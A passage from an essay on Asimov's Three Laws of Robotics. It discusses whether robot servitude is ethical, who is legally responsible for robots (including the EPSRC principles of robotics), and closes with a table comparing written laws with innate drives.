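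Others have made the first part of this argument more bluntly. The philosopher Aaron Sloman called the laws unethical in 2006, arguing that a robot as intelligent as a person shouldn't be subject to different ethical principles from people. Chris Stokes, a philosopher at Wuhan University quoted by the AI news site Mind Matters (2019), says that the Second Law fails because it keeps sentient beings as slaves, and that the Third leads to permanent social stratification.

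Petersen (2007) replies in *The ethics of robot servitude* by defending the design of robots that want to serve. A commentary from IEET, a technology ethics institute, splits his thesis into three claims: robots could be persons in the full moral sense, people could design them as dedicated servants, and designing them this way wouldn't wrong them. Andrew obeys although he wants to be free, but a robot with an innate drive to obey might never want anything else, so obedience wouldn't frustrate it.

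Critics of this view ask whether it would also be acceptable to engineer human beings who love serving. Most people would find that appalling, and the servants' contentment would make it worse. Petersen thinks the two cases differ, but the comparison shows that a robot's satisfaction with its drives can't settle whether it was right to build it that way.

Building the laws in as drives could also wrong the robot in another way, by making it suffer, which a written rule about self-protection need not do. If a pain drive involved real pain, a robot that ranked self-protection last would have to stand in a fire and suffer for as long as someone told it to. Nobody knows whether any artificial drive feels like anything, and Anderson admits that it would be very hard to establish that a real robot had moral standing.

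The branch that relies on Kant doesn't require robots to have feelings, but it assumes that abusing them makes people crueler, and a scene in a story is not evidence for this. If the assumption is true, designers could fairly simply have the robot refuse pointless orders to damage itself, through a written exception or a stronger drive for self-protection. They could also make the robot less humanlike, since by Anderson's own reasoning the argument gets stronger the more the robot resembles a person.

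### Who answers for the robot

Murphy and Woods think the biggest problem with the First Law is that it makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it, and a robot can't account for its decisions or pay compensation. Their own first law therefore applies to people, and forbids them to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They also want robots to carry recorders like the black boxes in aircraft.

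A British group reached a similar conclusion at a workshop in 2010 and published five principles online the following year. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, object most strongly to the fact that Asimov's laws tell robots how to behave, as if they were people. The five principles are instead for those who design, sell and use robots. In short:

1. Don't design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security.
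2. Design and operate them to comply with existing law, including privacy law. People, not robots, are the responsible agents.
3. Make them safe and secure, like other products.
4. Don't use an illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. Make it possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, confirms that the group that wrote the principles intended the first three as corrections of Asimov's laws. The first principle is much weaker than the First Law because it makes an exception for national security. The group went further than existing law on self-protection and decided that no robot should carry a weapon to defend itself. For the fifth principle, it considered a public register like the one for cars. BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots, has since incorporated the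 principles.

The case for making people responsible is strong, and it refutes the idea that a robot with the Three Laws could take the blame in place of its makers. But it isn't a reason to leave the laws out of the robot. A manufacturer who must sell a safe robot still needs a way to stop the arm before it hits a child, and a drive or a rule could do that. Two of the three laws that Murphy and Woods propose also govern the robot's own behavior.

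Learning makes responsibility harder to trace. Suppose a robot with a working aversion to crying spends three years with a family that laughs whenever it bumps into the youngest child, and then injures a visitor's child. The designer chose the drives and the family shaped the habits, and both may be needed to explain the injury. Boden and colleagues accept that designers and users can share the fault. Courts can handle shared fault, but they need records of what the robot learned and from whom, which a family may not want its robot to keep.

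In Asimov's stories, the manufacturer leases its robots and never sells them, so it stays responsible for each one and can withdraw old models after 25 years at most. Clarke notes that this makes it relatively easy to assign liability. Leasing would also give the maker of a robot with innate drives a chance to correct them, though the family would lose a robot that had grown up with its children.

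The table shows how each criticism applies to written laws and to innate drives.

| Criticism | Best reply | Written laws | Innate drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harm", "human" and "order" are vague | Clear cases remain clear, and narrow jobs need fewer words | Applies | Applies, but the boundary is hidden in a detector |
| No rule for harm to one person against another | Add a scale of harm | Applies | Drives always give an answer, but it may be arbitrary |
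| No rule for conflicting orders | Rank people by role | Applies | Applies |
| Fixed priorities give bad results | Rank the laws case by case | Applies | Applies, and the robot must learn the exceptions |
| The duty to rescue has no limit | Restrict it to people nearby | Applies | Mostly avoided if the drive responds only to what the robot senses |
| The Zeroth Law invites disastrous errors | Require near certainty | Applies | Mostly avoided, since no sensor measures humanity's welfare |
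| Important laws are missing | Add them | Applies | Applies, though a crude drive may cover some gaps by accident |
| Values change | Amend the laws or lease the robots | Applies weakly | Applies strongly |
| Rules need instincts to work on | Build the laws in as instincts | Applies | Supports them |
| The laws enslave a robot with moral standing | Design robots that want to serve | Applies | Disputed, and a pain drive might add suffering |
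| Abusing robots makes people crueler | Let robots refuse pointless damage | Applies if true | Applies if true |
| People, not robots, are responsible | Bind the makers and still build in safeguards | Applies only if the laws replace human liability | The same, but learning makes fault harder to trace |
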